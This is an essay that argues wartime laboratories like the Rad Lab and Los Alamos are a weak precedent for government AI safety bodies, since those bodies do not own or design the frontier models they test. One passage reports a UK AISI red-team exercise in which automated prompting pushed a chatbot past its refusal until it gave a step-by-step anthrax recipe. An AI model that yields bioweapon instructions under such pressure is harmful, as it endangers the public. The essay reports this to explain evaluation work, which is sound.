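# Wartime laboratories built their own hardware, government AI safety bodies borrow their models: how far the comparison fails

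## The comparison with wartime laboratories and the argument against it

The MIT Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos were American research laboratories of the Second World War. The federal government paid for both, and many of their scientists came from universities. The Radiation Laboratory, usually called the Rad Lab, opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October 1940 to develop microwave radar, and grew from about thirty physicists to nearly 4,000 staff by August 1945. Los Alamos opened in New Mexico in 1943 to design the bomb itself for the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Both laboratories' products were in use before the war ended. Nearly half of American wartime spending on radar went to equipment the Rad Lab had designed, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki came from Los Alamos.

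People who want a government to do urgent technical research have pointed to these laboratories ever since, partly because they were set up so quickly. In June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush won President Roosevelt's approval, with one page and a fifteen-minute meeting, for the committee that later founded the Rad Lab. The laboratory's physicists held their first group meeting that November. The precedent is attractive when a new technology looks both important and dangerous, because it suggests that the state can hire the best scientists it can find, pay for whatever they need, and have results within a few years.

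The Trump administration has applied the comparison to AI. On 24 November 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he asks for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He also credits that project with helping to lay the foundation for the Department of Energy, which now runs the mission, and its national laboratories. Members of the administration also brought up the Apollo programme, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

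Trump's version of the comparison is fairly modest. It concerns how hard the government should try to use AI for science, and leaves AI safety aside. Advocates of government AI safety research need the precedent to support a stronger claim. They reason that since state laboratories have mastered hard technologies before, a state laboratory can come to understand a dangerous technology and make it safer. But the laboratories of the 1940s designed the devices they worked on, while the government bodies that study advanced AI work on models that private companies design, train and own, and can withhold.

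### The models and the bodies that test them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A program sets these weights through training. It gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better, repeating this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training work in a similar way but reward answers that human or automatic graders prefer. Training uses compute, the computing capacity needed to train or run models, which developers measure in chips or arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

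Whoever holds a model's weights can run, inspect and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves and let customers send questions to a copy that the company controls. Outsiders with only this access can still carry out an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or can be made to do. An evaluation done before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

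The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one evaluation. Four experts in a government building in London spent a Tuesday in May trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe.

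Those four work for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies whose models it now tests. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, and that month a minister told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government announced that it would break up that department and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

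The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has £360 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, many of them former employees of the AI companies or the intelligence agencies. It has no regulatory power, but ministers listen to it. Until September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung gave up the dual role for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

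The American counterpart is much smaller and has been renamed twice. The Commerce Department created it under Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Under Trump the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, as SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, noted at the time. It sits within NIST, the federal standards agency. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order in which Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" across the federal government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) traces that change at NASA. NIST still lists some of the center's work under CAISI, the more familiar name.

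According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center checks foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. It is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is a rather odd duty for a testing body.

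Sources differ on the center's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in an AI policy newsletter from July 2026, gives about $15 million by adding half of a two-year federal loan, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both ratios imply that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people.

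The administration removed one CAISI director within days of the appointment in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

### The argument in four steps

Call the power to specify a device, hold its prototype, take it apart, change it and choose who manufactures it design authority. A disanalogy is a respect in which two things under comparison differ, and which weakens conclusions carried from one to the other. The argument is that design authority is a disanalogy between the wartime laboratories and today's government AI safety bodies, and a serious one:

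1. The older laboratories had design authority over the things they studied.
2. Government AI safety bodies do not have design authority over frontier models.
3. What a laboratory can learn about a thing, and what it can change in it, depends on design authority.
4. So the success of the older laboratories is weak evidence of what government AI safety bodies can achieve.

Critics of Manhattan Project comparisons usually make different objections. They point out that Los Alamos started from physics that was largely understood, whereas nobody has a theory that predicts what a trained model will do. They add that Los Alamos had a single deliverable, while AI safety has no obvious end point, and that it depended on secrecy that would be hard to impose on a commercial industry and might be harmful if imposed. These may well be good objections, but unlike the argument above, they would all still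 apply if a government trained its own frontier model.

The second of the four steps is the easiest to check against current events. It would be false if any government body held a frontier model's weights and was free to alter them, trained such a model itself, or had a legal power to make a developer change a model to its specification. The evidence so far supports the step. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. In November a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the second of which is a lack of statutory powers for model access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. American law does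 reach the companies based in the United States, but CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. In Transformer's judgement, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

Open-weight models complicate this step because a government laboratory can download one and do what it likes with it, and the best of them are not far behind the frontier. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So the claim is safe only for models at the frontier. Even with an open-weight model, the laboratory gets the finished model, usually with little record of how the developer made it, and has no say in how the developer makes the next one.

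A sceptic should attack the third step, and car regulation gives grounds for doing so. ABC News brings up the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The agency designs no cars, yet it has clearly learned a lot about them and made them safer. If AI models are like cars in this respect, design authority is useful but not necessary. A defender of the argument can reply that the agency has the actual car and may destroy it, and that the law lets it set standards for the manufacturer, while UK AISI often has neither the model itself nor that legal power. The reply is fair, but a defender who makes it accepts that physical possession and legal power together can achieve much of what design authority does.

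It also helps to split the third step in two, because a team can learn about a model without being able to change it. The London team learned that a model's safeguards could fail, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that they needed the weights to do so. But they could not repair the safeguards. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said of the companies that receive the institute's results, "They try to fix it, report something back to us". According to the MPs, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company's view of the risk differs from the government's. Evidence that outsiders with question-and-answer access reliably find what researchers with the weights and training records find would refute the part of the step about learning. The part about changing the model looks stronger, and it would take something like the car agency's legal powers to get round it.

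The fourth step is an inference, so it can fail even if the earlier steps are true. If the wartime laboratories succeeded mainly because they had money and many very good people, and design authority was incidental, then a modern body with the same money and people could expect similar success without it. The modern bodies currently have neither on that scale. The Rad Lab received $106.8 million in contracts, about $1.5 billion in 2025 prices, over a little more than five years. That is nearly $300 million a year in 2025 prices, more than three times UK AISI's budget and some twenty times CAISI's. A legislature could close that funding gap in a single budget, but more funding would not secure design authority over someone else's model unless the owner agreed to sell it.

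The conclusion that the comparison is weak evidence does not mean that the government bodies will fail. UK AISI may achieve a great deal, but the reason to believe in it would then be its own record, not Los Alamos.

The remaining step is the first one, the historical claim that the older laboratories had design authority. To refute it, one would have to show that manufacturers decided what the equipment should be and the laboratories merely tested it, or that a manufacturer could refuse to hand over a device. Showing only that the laboratories bought in parts, or relied on other people's money and materials, would not be enough. There is some reason to suspect that manufacturers had this kind of control, since Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry all had representatives on the committee that oversaw the Rad Lab. If any of them had been able to keep a radar set sealed,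 or take it back, that company would have been in roughly the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic are now.

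## How the older laboratories designed what contractors built

The Rad Lab designed the SCR-584, one of its most widely used radars, to aim anti-aircraft guns. General Electric and Westinghouse built it but did not control its specifications. In August 1943, as the first sets came off the production lines, the companies needed official authorisation to relax the test limit on a single motor.

A laboratory can have design authority without inventing every part, running a factory or deciding where an army will use the finished device. The Rad Lab got its key component from Britain and a lot of engineering from industry. The manufacturers had no design authority, but the army kept part of it by setting the performance it wanted and signing the production contracts.

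The laboratory's contracts helped to preserve this arrangement by giving the government title to inventions made there. A looser clause would have given it only a licence.

### A gun-aiming radar, from the roof to the factory

In early 1941 American anti-aircraft gunners found their targets with searchlights and tracked them by hand, and the army's fire-control radar used waves too long for accurate aiming. The Signal Corps, the army branch responsible for radar, proposed a replacement that January. British and Canadian teams were working on a fairly simple design that added microwave radar to manual tracking. The Rad Lab's physicists wanted a radar that would lock on to an aircraft and automatically follow it through its turns.

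To follow an aircraft, the dish had to detect its own pointing errors. The Science Museum Group's *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944* describes the method. The aerial sent out its beam slightly off the centre line of the dish, and a motor spun the beam around that line so that it traced a cone. An aircraft exactly on the centre line returned an echo of constant strength. If the aircraft was off to one side, the echo grew and faded with each turn. The timing of the change showed which way the dish had to move, and motors then moved it. The set also had an electronic gate, a circuit that picked out the echo of one aircraft so that the dish would not follow the others.

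A team that included the physicists Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport built the first version of the radar on a roof at MIT. They took a motor-driven gun turret from a General Electric bomber programme and put a camera where the guns had been. Boston had too little air traffic for testing, so a Harvard geologist flew his own light plane around Cambridge while Davenport sat in the back and reported by radio. On 31 May 1941 the radar followed the plane automatically, which no radar had done before.

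The following month the laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, approved the purchase of a truck. The team rebuilt the radar inside it and called it XT-1, for "experimental truck". They meant to use it for more research, but the army's trials changed their plans. Davenport recalled in a 2008 interview, summarised in Jacobson's *Dr. Lee Losee Davenport and the Development of Radar*, that he drove the truck to Fort Hancock in New Jersey with an armed guard in the next seat. The attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted the tests there, and the truck went on to Fort Monroe in Virginia in February 1942.

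The army's Coast Artillery Board made more than sixty tracking runs with the XT-1 radar at Fort Monroe. The radar's probable error was about twenty yards in range and less than one mil in angle (one mil is about ten yards at 10,000 yards). When the testers connected it to an aiming computer from Bell Labs, the guns shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds. The board judged XT-1 better than any comparable equipment it had tested, and on 2 April 1942 the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 copies under the name SCR-584.

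The laboratory chose the principle, built the prototype and showed that it worked before the army placed a production order. The army then based its requirements on the result and revised them that December. *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), a Signal Corps laboratory progress report published by the InfoAge museum in New Jersey, states that the set had to track aircraft out to 32,000 yards and give early warning out to 60,000.

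Davenport remembered the manufacturers' instructions as "Don't change a thing." He also remembered an order for 1,700 sets from each of the two companies, but the better figure is nearly 1,700 altogether. Jacobson notes that nobody checked the interviews for accuracy. FortWiki's *SCR 584* lists Chrysler as a third builder, and Tactical Notebook's *Repurposing Radar* credits Chrysler alone with 1,837 sets. That number may well be a count of mounts and spares instead of complete radars, since an automobile manufacturer made precision antenna mounts for the laboratory's radars.

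Factories could not simply copy the prototype. A radar with the same parts in the same places often performed worse, and engineers had to rework many designs for production. In one case described in the 1943 report, Rad Lab staff opened up new sets at General Electric's plant and found that a tube in the gate circuit was oscillating on its own at about 220 million cycles per second. The circuits that followed it amplified the stray signal until it looked like a real gate signal in the part of the radar meant to pick out one aircraft. The remedy was to put a small resistor in the leads of two tubes and move a wire to the other side of a socket.

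The Rad Lab found the fault and the Signal Corps laboratory asked for the change, so the two shared authority at this stage. According to the same report, the Signal Corps supervised the factories closely. While the army tested the first General Electric and Westinghouse sets at Camp Davis in North Carolina, the Signal Corps laboratory wanted each company's first set of every month to go through a shorter version of those tests for the next four months, in case quality slipped. The laboratory even recorded its approval of a substitute oscilloscope for the test bench.

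Holding the prototype also let the government test it against attack. The physicist Winfield Salisbury worked at the Radio Research Laboratory, a sister organisation that developed ways to jam enemy radar. Vannevar Bush and Alfred Loomis, who chaired the committee overseeing the Rad Lab, asked him to find out whether an enemy could jam the experimental SCR-584. According to Salisbury's *SCR-584 Jamming*, he had access to the design and its wiring diagrams, an advantage they hoped no enemy would have. From the diagrams he concluded that the gate was a weak point, because it controlled the powerful motors that pointed the dish.

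Getting insisted that nobody could jam the radar and stood on top of the truck, next to the antenna, during the test. Salisbury's crew flew towards it in an old bomber and switched on their jammer. The dish swung wildly and knocked Getting to the ground. Getting blamed an equipment failure and demanded another test, which never took place. The only account is Salisbury's, from decades later, and he gives the dish a diameter of ten feet when the production model's was six. Still, his method shows how access to a design can help an attacker. He worked out from the drawings where to attack before sending any signal, which someone who had only the radar's emissions to study could hardly have done. The same difference comes up with levels of access to AI models.

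The laboratory's staff then worked overseas to prepare the radar for combat. Davenport waterproofed nineteen sets in Wales so that the army could get them ashore in Normandy. In the summer of 1944, staff from the laboratory's branch in England helped to adapt the SCR-584, which had been designed to track enemy bombers, so that ground controllers could track friendly fighters and radio corrections until the pilots reached targets they could not see. At a demonstration on 25 June, a squadron leader guided in this way dived at the camouflaged officers who had come to watch. The first modified set reached Normandy on 9 July.

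### Six early-warning sets and a shop for urgent orders

The SCR-584 went from prototype to mass production, but the laboratory's Microwave Early Warning radar, or MEW, never reached mass production during the war. Luis Alvarez, another of the laboratory's physicists, conceived it in the months after Pearl Harbor, when an air attack on the American West Coast seemed possible. It weighed 66 tonnes and needed eight trucks. A row of 106 small aerials in front of its 25-foot-wide reflector produced a beam only 0.8 degrees across, which could detect aircraft almost 200 miles away.

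Early versions of the antenna sent out strong side beams, so an aircraft several degrees off to one side could appear on the screen as straight ahead. In May 1942 Alvarez put a second set of aerials between the existing ones and reversed every other aerial, so that all of them radiated in step. The side beams shrank, and airport radars used the same arrangement after the war. Alvarez could make the change because the antenna was in his own laboratory. If a supplier had kept it sealed, he could have reported the fault and waited for a new version.

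General Electric received an order for 100 MEW sets in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand, and these were the only ones available for use in the war. (The usual total of six apparently includes an earlier set that the Signal Corps tested in Florida.) The first went to the Devon coast in January 1944. On 20 March, before engineers had installed its communications, trainee operators noticed a formation 170 miles out over the Atlantic. They telephoned a nearby station, which worked out that these were fourteen lost American bombers, with 140 men aboard, about to ditch. Controllers gave the pilots their position and directed them home.

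The laboratory could do this kind of work because it had its own model shop, the Research Construction Company. The National Defense Research Committee, the laboratory's parent body, had authorised the shop in September 1941, and it soon became a small emergency factory. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Signal Corps ordered fifty sets of another radar, the SCR-582. Five of them became the first ground-based microwave radars used in combat, during the invasion of North Africa in November 1942.

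The shop made batches of twenty or fifty units in the months before a factory could start. Nobody else was responsible for this work, because research groups in the services considered their work finished once a device had been demonstrated, and procurement offices disliked buying anything not yet standardised for mass production. Between 1943 and 1945, the army and navy received more than $30 million worth of equipment through urgent orders of this kind, about a fifth of the money allocated to the government division that supervised the laboratory.

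When DuBridge and his colleagues proposed to expand the laboratory after Pearl Harbor, several industry representatives on the oversight committee objected that it was encroaching on industry's territory and was not properly set up for engineering work. Their objection is probably the best evidence that manufacturers wanted more control than they had. Loomis argued that the laboratory had to follow its designs through to the field, and the committee recommended that the laboratory hire several times as many scientists and engineers.

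The laboratory had authority over a radar's design but no say in how commanders used the finished set. The air force sent one MEW to the Pacific island of Saipan in 1944, where commanders thought their existing defences were good enough and left it in crates at a supply dump. On the night of 27 November Japanese aircraft came in beneath the coverage of the older radars. The attacks that followed destroyed eleven B-29 bombers and killed 45 Americans. The MEW became fully operational on 3 January 1945 and that day detected a raid 150 miles out, early enough for fighters to intercept it.

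### Nuclear weapons: one agency designs, another produces

Los Alamos had even more control over its product than the Rad Lab did. Industrial contractors ran the huge plants in Tennessee and Washington state that made the uranium and plutonium, but the laboratory decided how to use the metals. Its most important decision, in the summer of 1944, was to abandon its plan for a plutonium bomb that fired one piece of the metal into another, as in a gun. Emilio Segrè's group had found that plutonium from a reactor gave off far more stray neutrons than the design could tolerate. The chain reaction would have started too early and the bomb would have fizzled.

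The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun that July. By August it had reorganised around a much harder method, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. It tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than a year later. It needed no manufacturer's agreement for any of this, because the measurement, the cancelled design and the new design were all its own.

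During the Cold War the government formalised this arrangement by dividing the work between design agencies and production agencies. A design agency is the laboratory responsible for a particular weapon. It produces the drawings and specifications and has to vouch for the weapon as long as it is in service. A production agency is a plant that makes or assembles parts to those specifications and needs the design agency's agreement to depart from them. The government set up a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

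The split between design and production still exists. The Department of Defense lists Los Alamos as the design agency for the W76, W78 and W88 warheads and the B61 family of bombs. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the whole system, describes Livermore as a design laboratory too, responsible for the safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package in Livermore's weapons. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs most of the non-nuclear parts.

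The weapons are produced at sites outside the laboratories. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise and Nuclear Weapons Complex Fact Sheet* (2024), the Y-12 plant in Tennessee makes uranium components, Kansas City makes the non-nuclear ones, Savannah River in South Carolina supports tritium production, and Pantex in Texas assembles the weapons and takes them apart. Honeywell, a private company, has managed the Kansas City plant for the government.

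Contractors run the weapons laboratories as well as the plants, though the two do different work. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* describes a complex made up mainly of nine sites that the government owns and contractors operate, including the three laboratories. A company runs Livermore, for example. Because the government owns the sites, a contractor that fell out with it could leave its contract but could not take the weapon.

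The military also has a formal role. Under a 1953 agreement between the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, the two sides cooperate on each weapon in numbered phases. According to the NNSA's manual on development and production, a 1984 supplement divides up the work in the joint feasibility studies, the cost studies and the engineering that follows. As with the SCR-584, the customer has a say in what the device must do, and the laboratory works out how.

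The laboratories could set off their own designs and measure the results until 1992, when the United States stopped after more than a thousand nuclear tests. Livermore's first test, in March 1953, was an embarrassment because the explosion was so weak that it left much of the test tower standing. But the device was Livermore's own design, so its physicists could use the measurements to revise it and try again.

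Without nuclear tests, the laboratories depend much more on taking weapons apart and on indirect measurement. Pantex dismantles a sample of weapons from the stockpile to look for ageing and defects. Los Alamos X-rays mock weapons as they implode in non-nuclear tests. The military also flies test versions in which instruments replace the nuclear parts. Each year the laboratories use this evidence to assess whether the weapons they designed remain safe and reliable.

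Under the formal split between design and production, a design agency cannot get new parts without a working factory. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of American weapons, stopped production in 1989 after federal agents raided it over environmental violations. Los Alamos eventually made replacement cores for the W88 warhead in its own plutonium facility, but the first was not ready for the stockpile until 2007, nearly two decades later. Los Alamos could take over production because the government owned the specifications and the laboratory, which had written them, could judge whether the new cores matched.

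### SAGE: a laboratory's computer and IBM's production model

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the computer network that the US Air Force used to watch for Soviet bombers and guide fighters towards them. It is perhaps the closest of the three cases to AI, since the product was a computer and the manufacturer was the strongest company in its industry. SAGE grew out of a flight simulator project that the navy asked MIT to take on towards the end of the war. Jay Forrester, the young engineer in charge, decided that the simulator needed a fast digital computer, and building that computer, called Whirlwind, gradually became the project's aim instead.

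After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the air force wanted a way to combine the reports of many radars. Whirlwind was one of very few computers fast enough to react to events as they happened. In a test in April 1951, it used radar data to guide an aircraft to its target. That year MIT set up the Lincoln Laboratory with military money to develop a complete air-defence system, and Forrester's group joined the laboratory.

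Whirlwind contained thousands of vacuum tubes, and a computer for air defence could not stop each time one failed. Forrester's engineers cut open failed tubes and traced many of the failures to silicon in the metal of one electrode. Manufacturers then made tubes without the silicon, and these lasted far longer. During maintenance, the engineers also raised or lowered the voltage in one section after another until the weakest parts failed, then replaced those parts before they could fail in normal use. They called this marginal checking. It required access to every circuit, and the designers built it into the SAGE computers as well.

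They treated the computer's memory in much the same way. Whirlwind first stored its data as spots of electric charge on tubes, which were expensive and unreliable. Forrester proposed tiny magnetic rings instead. His group built a separate computer just to test the new memory, then moved it into Whirlwind in August 1953. The machine became much faster, and the time engineers spent maintaining the memory fell from hours a day to hours a week. A group that only rented time on someone else's computer could have complained about the tubes but not replaced them.

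Lincoln Laboratory also chose the manufacturer. In 1952 Forrester and some of his colleagues visited several companies, including Remington Rand and Raytheon, and picked IBM. Engineers from the laboratory and IBM then met repeatedly to settle the design of the production computer, the AN/FSQ-7. IBM did a large share of the engineering, and the machine was far from a copy of Whirlwind, but the laboratory kept responsibility for the design and placed its own engineers at IBM's plant.

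Meanwhile the laboratory was testing the whole system on a small scale. It connected Whirlwind to radars on Cape Cod and elsewhere in New England, and air force crews practised with it while real aircraft acted as attackers. The laboratory used what it learned from the exercises to improve the programs and the design while IBM was still preparing for production. In 1955 IBM delivered a prototype AN/FSQ-7 to Lincoln Laboratory, so the designers had the production version in their own building for more than three years before the first operational centre opened in New Jersey in July 1958. More than twenty centres followed, most with two computers so that one could take over if the other failed.

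The work gave IBM experience that no competitor could match in building large, reliable machines, and IBM used magnetic memory across its commercial range. But MIT held the rights to Forrester's patent on the memory, and after a long dispute IBM paid the university $13 million in 1964 to use it.

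## Where the older laboratories depended on others, and why it cost them less

The Rad Lab's microwave radars all needed the cavity magnetron, which the physicists John Randall and Harry Boot had invented in Birmingham eight months before the laboratory opened. Radar designers wanted short wavelengths because a dish produces a narrow beam only if it is much wider than the wavelength, and aircraft can carry only small dishes. Before the magnetron, nobody could generate enough power at those wavelengths. The best American tube, the klystron, gave about one watt at ten centimetres. In February 1940 Randall and Boot drilled cavities into a block of copper and used a magnet to make electrons circle past the openings, which set up strong oscillations. Their first version produced about 500 watts. By that summer engineers at the British company GEC had reached 15,000.

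Some British officials did not want to give the magnetron to a country whose companies could make a fortune from it. Winston Churchill ended the argument in August 1940 and sent Henry Tizard, a government scientific adviser, to Washington to exchange secrets with the Americans. The Tizard Mission brought a box of blueprints and a magnetron. On 19 September, after a US Navy representative had described a microwave tube that produced only tens of watts, the British radar physicist Edward Bowen took out the magnetron. Bell Labs tested it on 6 October, measured about 15,000 watts, and delivered the first thirty copies before the end of the month. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), a study of the agency that ran most American wartime research, calls the magnetron the cornerstone of the American radar programme.

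The British had handed over the device with its drawings, and an American company could soon make more, so withdrawing the original would have achieved very little. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer giving a government laboratory a model's weights, along with the data and instructions for training it again.

Industry had a larger part in the SCR-720, a radar that helped night fighters find enemy aircraft. The idea also came from Britain, where researchers wanted to spin a dish around a vertical axis while tilting it up and down, so that the beam swept the sky in stripes. They could not work out how to feed microwave power to a spinning aerial. The Rad Lab solved the problem and flew a working set in the nose of an old bomber on 10 March 1941.

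Western Electric, which manufactured Bell's designs, turned this into the SCR-520, a 600-pound radar in twelve pieces, and made only 108 of them. Its engineers then redesigned the set as the SCR-720, which was simpler and weighed 412 pounds. The Royal Air Force had cancelled its order for the earlier radar but bought this one and kept it in service well into the 1950s. The SCR-720 was probably as much the company's design as the laboratory's.

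Since factories could not simply copy a prototype, companies sent engineers to the laboratory to study each device and prepare the drawings. According to Gross and Sampat, in the last years of the war those engineers often stayed with a project from start to finish. The laboratory relied on what the companies knew, but its staff could watch the companies apply it.

### DuPont's spare tubes

At Hanford, in Washington state, the chemical company DuPont changed the scientists' reactor design, and the change proved essential. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had worked out how a nuclear reactor could turn uranium into plutonium. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, asked DuPont to design, build and run full-size reactors because the company usually designed and built its own plants. DuPont's managers protested that they knew no physics.

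The company was also worried about its reputation, because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it agreed to work for one dollar over its costs, promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered all its patents to the government.

Each reactor was a block of graphite 36 feet wide, 36 feet high and 24 feet deep, with horizontal aluminium tubes running through it. Workers loaded the tubes with short cylinders of uranium, called slugs, and pumped river water past them for cooling. When a uranium atom split, it released neutrons. Some of these split more atoms and kept the reaction going, and others turned uranium into plutonium. The Chicago design had 1,500 tubes in a circle. DuPont's engineers added tubes in the corners, bringing the total to 2,004.

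Atomic Archive also notes that some scientists complained DuPont was too cautious. Accounts differ on who at the company deserves credit for the extra capacity. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, plant veteran Roger Rohrbacher retells a story in which DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt asked Groves who would get the blame if the plant failed, and Groves asked how many more tubes he wanted. The foundation says the engineer George Graves had pushed Greenewalt to ask. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Bankoff (2004), also a participant, instead credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, who allowed a one-third margin because chemical engineers normally did.

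Operators began running the first reactor at low power late on 26 September 1944. After about an hour the power started to fall, and by the next evening the reactor had shut itself down. It restarted the following morning, then shut down again when the operators raised the power. Greenewalt plotted the decline and thought it must come from radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler worked out that some fragments of split uranium were decaying into iodine and then into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. Xenon built up until too few neutrons were left to sustain the reaction, and once enough of it had decayed, the reaction could start again. Walter Zinn confirmed the explanation by running a smaller reactor near Chicago at full power for twelve hours and seeing the same pattern.

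The remedy was more uranium, which the operators could load into the spare tubes. Rohrbacher thought the reactor probably would not have run at all without the spare tubes, which seems too strong. By one calculation, it could reach 94 megawatts with 1,600 tubes loaded and 216 with all 2,004, while DuPont had designed it for 250. With the original 1,500 tubes, it would presumably have run at less than 40 per cent of its intended power, and the plutonium for the first bombs would have come much more slowly.

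DuPont's extra tubes are a problem for the claim that the older laboratories had design authority over what they studied. The Metallurgical Laboratory did not have final authority over the reactor, and the design it preferred would have served the project badly. But DuPont did not have final authority either, since Groves could have refused the extra tubes and the government owned the site and everything on it. Physicists from the project, including Wheeler and Enrico Fermi, were in the control room when the reactor failed and could see every reading.

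The plant also stayed where it was when the contractor left. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, DuPont's wartime president recalls that the company wanted to get out entirely soon after the war and handed the operation to General Electric, which was keen to take it. DuPont soon returned. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that it agreed to build the government's hydrogen-bomb plant for another one-dollar fee. An AI company that pulled out of an arrangement with a government would normally keep its model.

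### Money, patents and war powers

The aluminium tubes came closer to giving a supplier a hold over the project. Bankoff writes that the tubes needed ribs of a different alloy so that the slugs would not stick after months in flowing water. Only Alcoa, the aluminium company, had the process, and only Alcoa had a machine long enough to make 50-foot tubes. It was using that machine to make wing spars for bombers. Three academics from the Metallurgical Laboratory brought the company a federal directive to stop making spars and produce about 2,000 tubes to their design. They had some trouble convincing the managers that they were serious, but Alcoa made the tubes.

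The government had similar powers elsewhere. It took the land at Hanford under the Second War Powers Act, and the Manhattan Project had the highest priority for scarce materials. The Commissioner of Patents could forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. No AI safety body has authority close to what those three academics had.

Contractors mostly did not need such orders, because the government was paying them. The National Defense Research Committee, which founded the Rad Lab, became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in 1941. By Gross and Sampat's count, OSRD spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. It paid contractors' overheads as well as their direct costs, which was new at the time. By 1945 the armed forces had also bought more than $3 billion worth of radar. A company that made a gun-aiming radar could sell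 it only to the government or to allied armed forces.

Ownership of inventions caused more trouble. Under the committee's original patent clause, the government alone decided whether to patent an invention that came out of the contract, and who would own the rights. Several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best staff, at cost, to work on problems that were often close to their normal business. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, later wrote that a company might be shut out of its own invention while the government licensed it to competitors.

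After long negotiations the committee wrote a replacement, known as the long form. It required contractors to report every invention but gave them the first right to patent it. In return the government received an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to make and use the invention for military, naval and national defence purposes. The committee had wanted the licence to cover all government purposes but failed to get this. If a contractor chose not to apply for a patent, the government could apply instead and give the contractor a free licence.

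The committee kept the original clause, which became known as the short form, for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. These included the Rad Lab, the rocket work at the California Institute of Technology and submarine detection at Columbia University. The government could normally expect to own what these projects produced.

Early contracts for atomic research used the long form. According to the official history of the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that built the bomb, Roosevelt ordered officials in the summer of 1942 to control as much of the project as possible through patents. The officials renegotiated the earlier contracts into the short form, backdated to the day each contract began. For companies that brought a lot of their own expertise, they agreed a compromise: the government decided who held title to an invention,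 and the company kept at least a licence to use it outside the project's field.

Some companies still bargained. General Electric at first insisted on keeping title to any invention that was not important to the project, but later accepted the standard clauses. DuPont, by contrast, demanded a contract at Hanford that gave it no patent rights and did not require it to report inventions.

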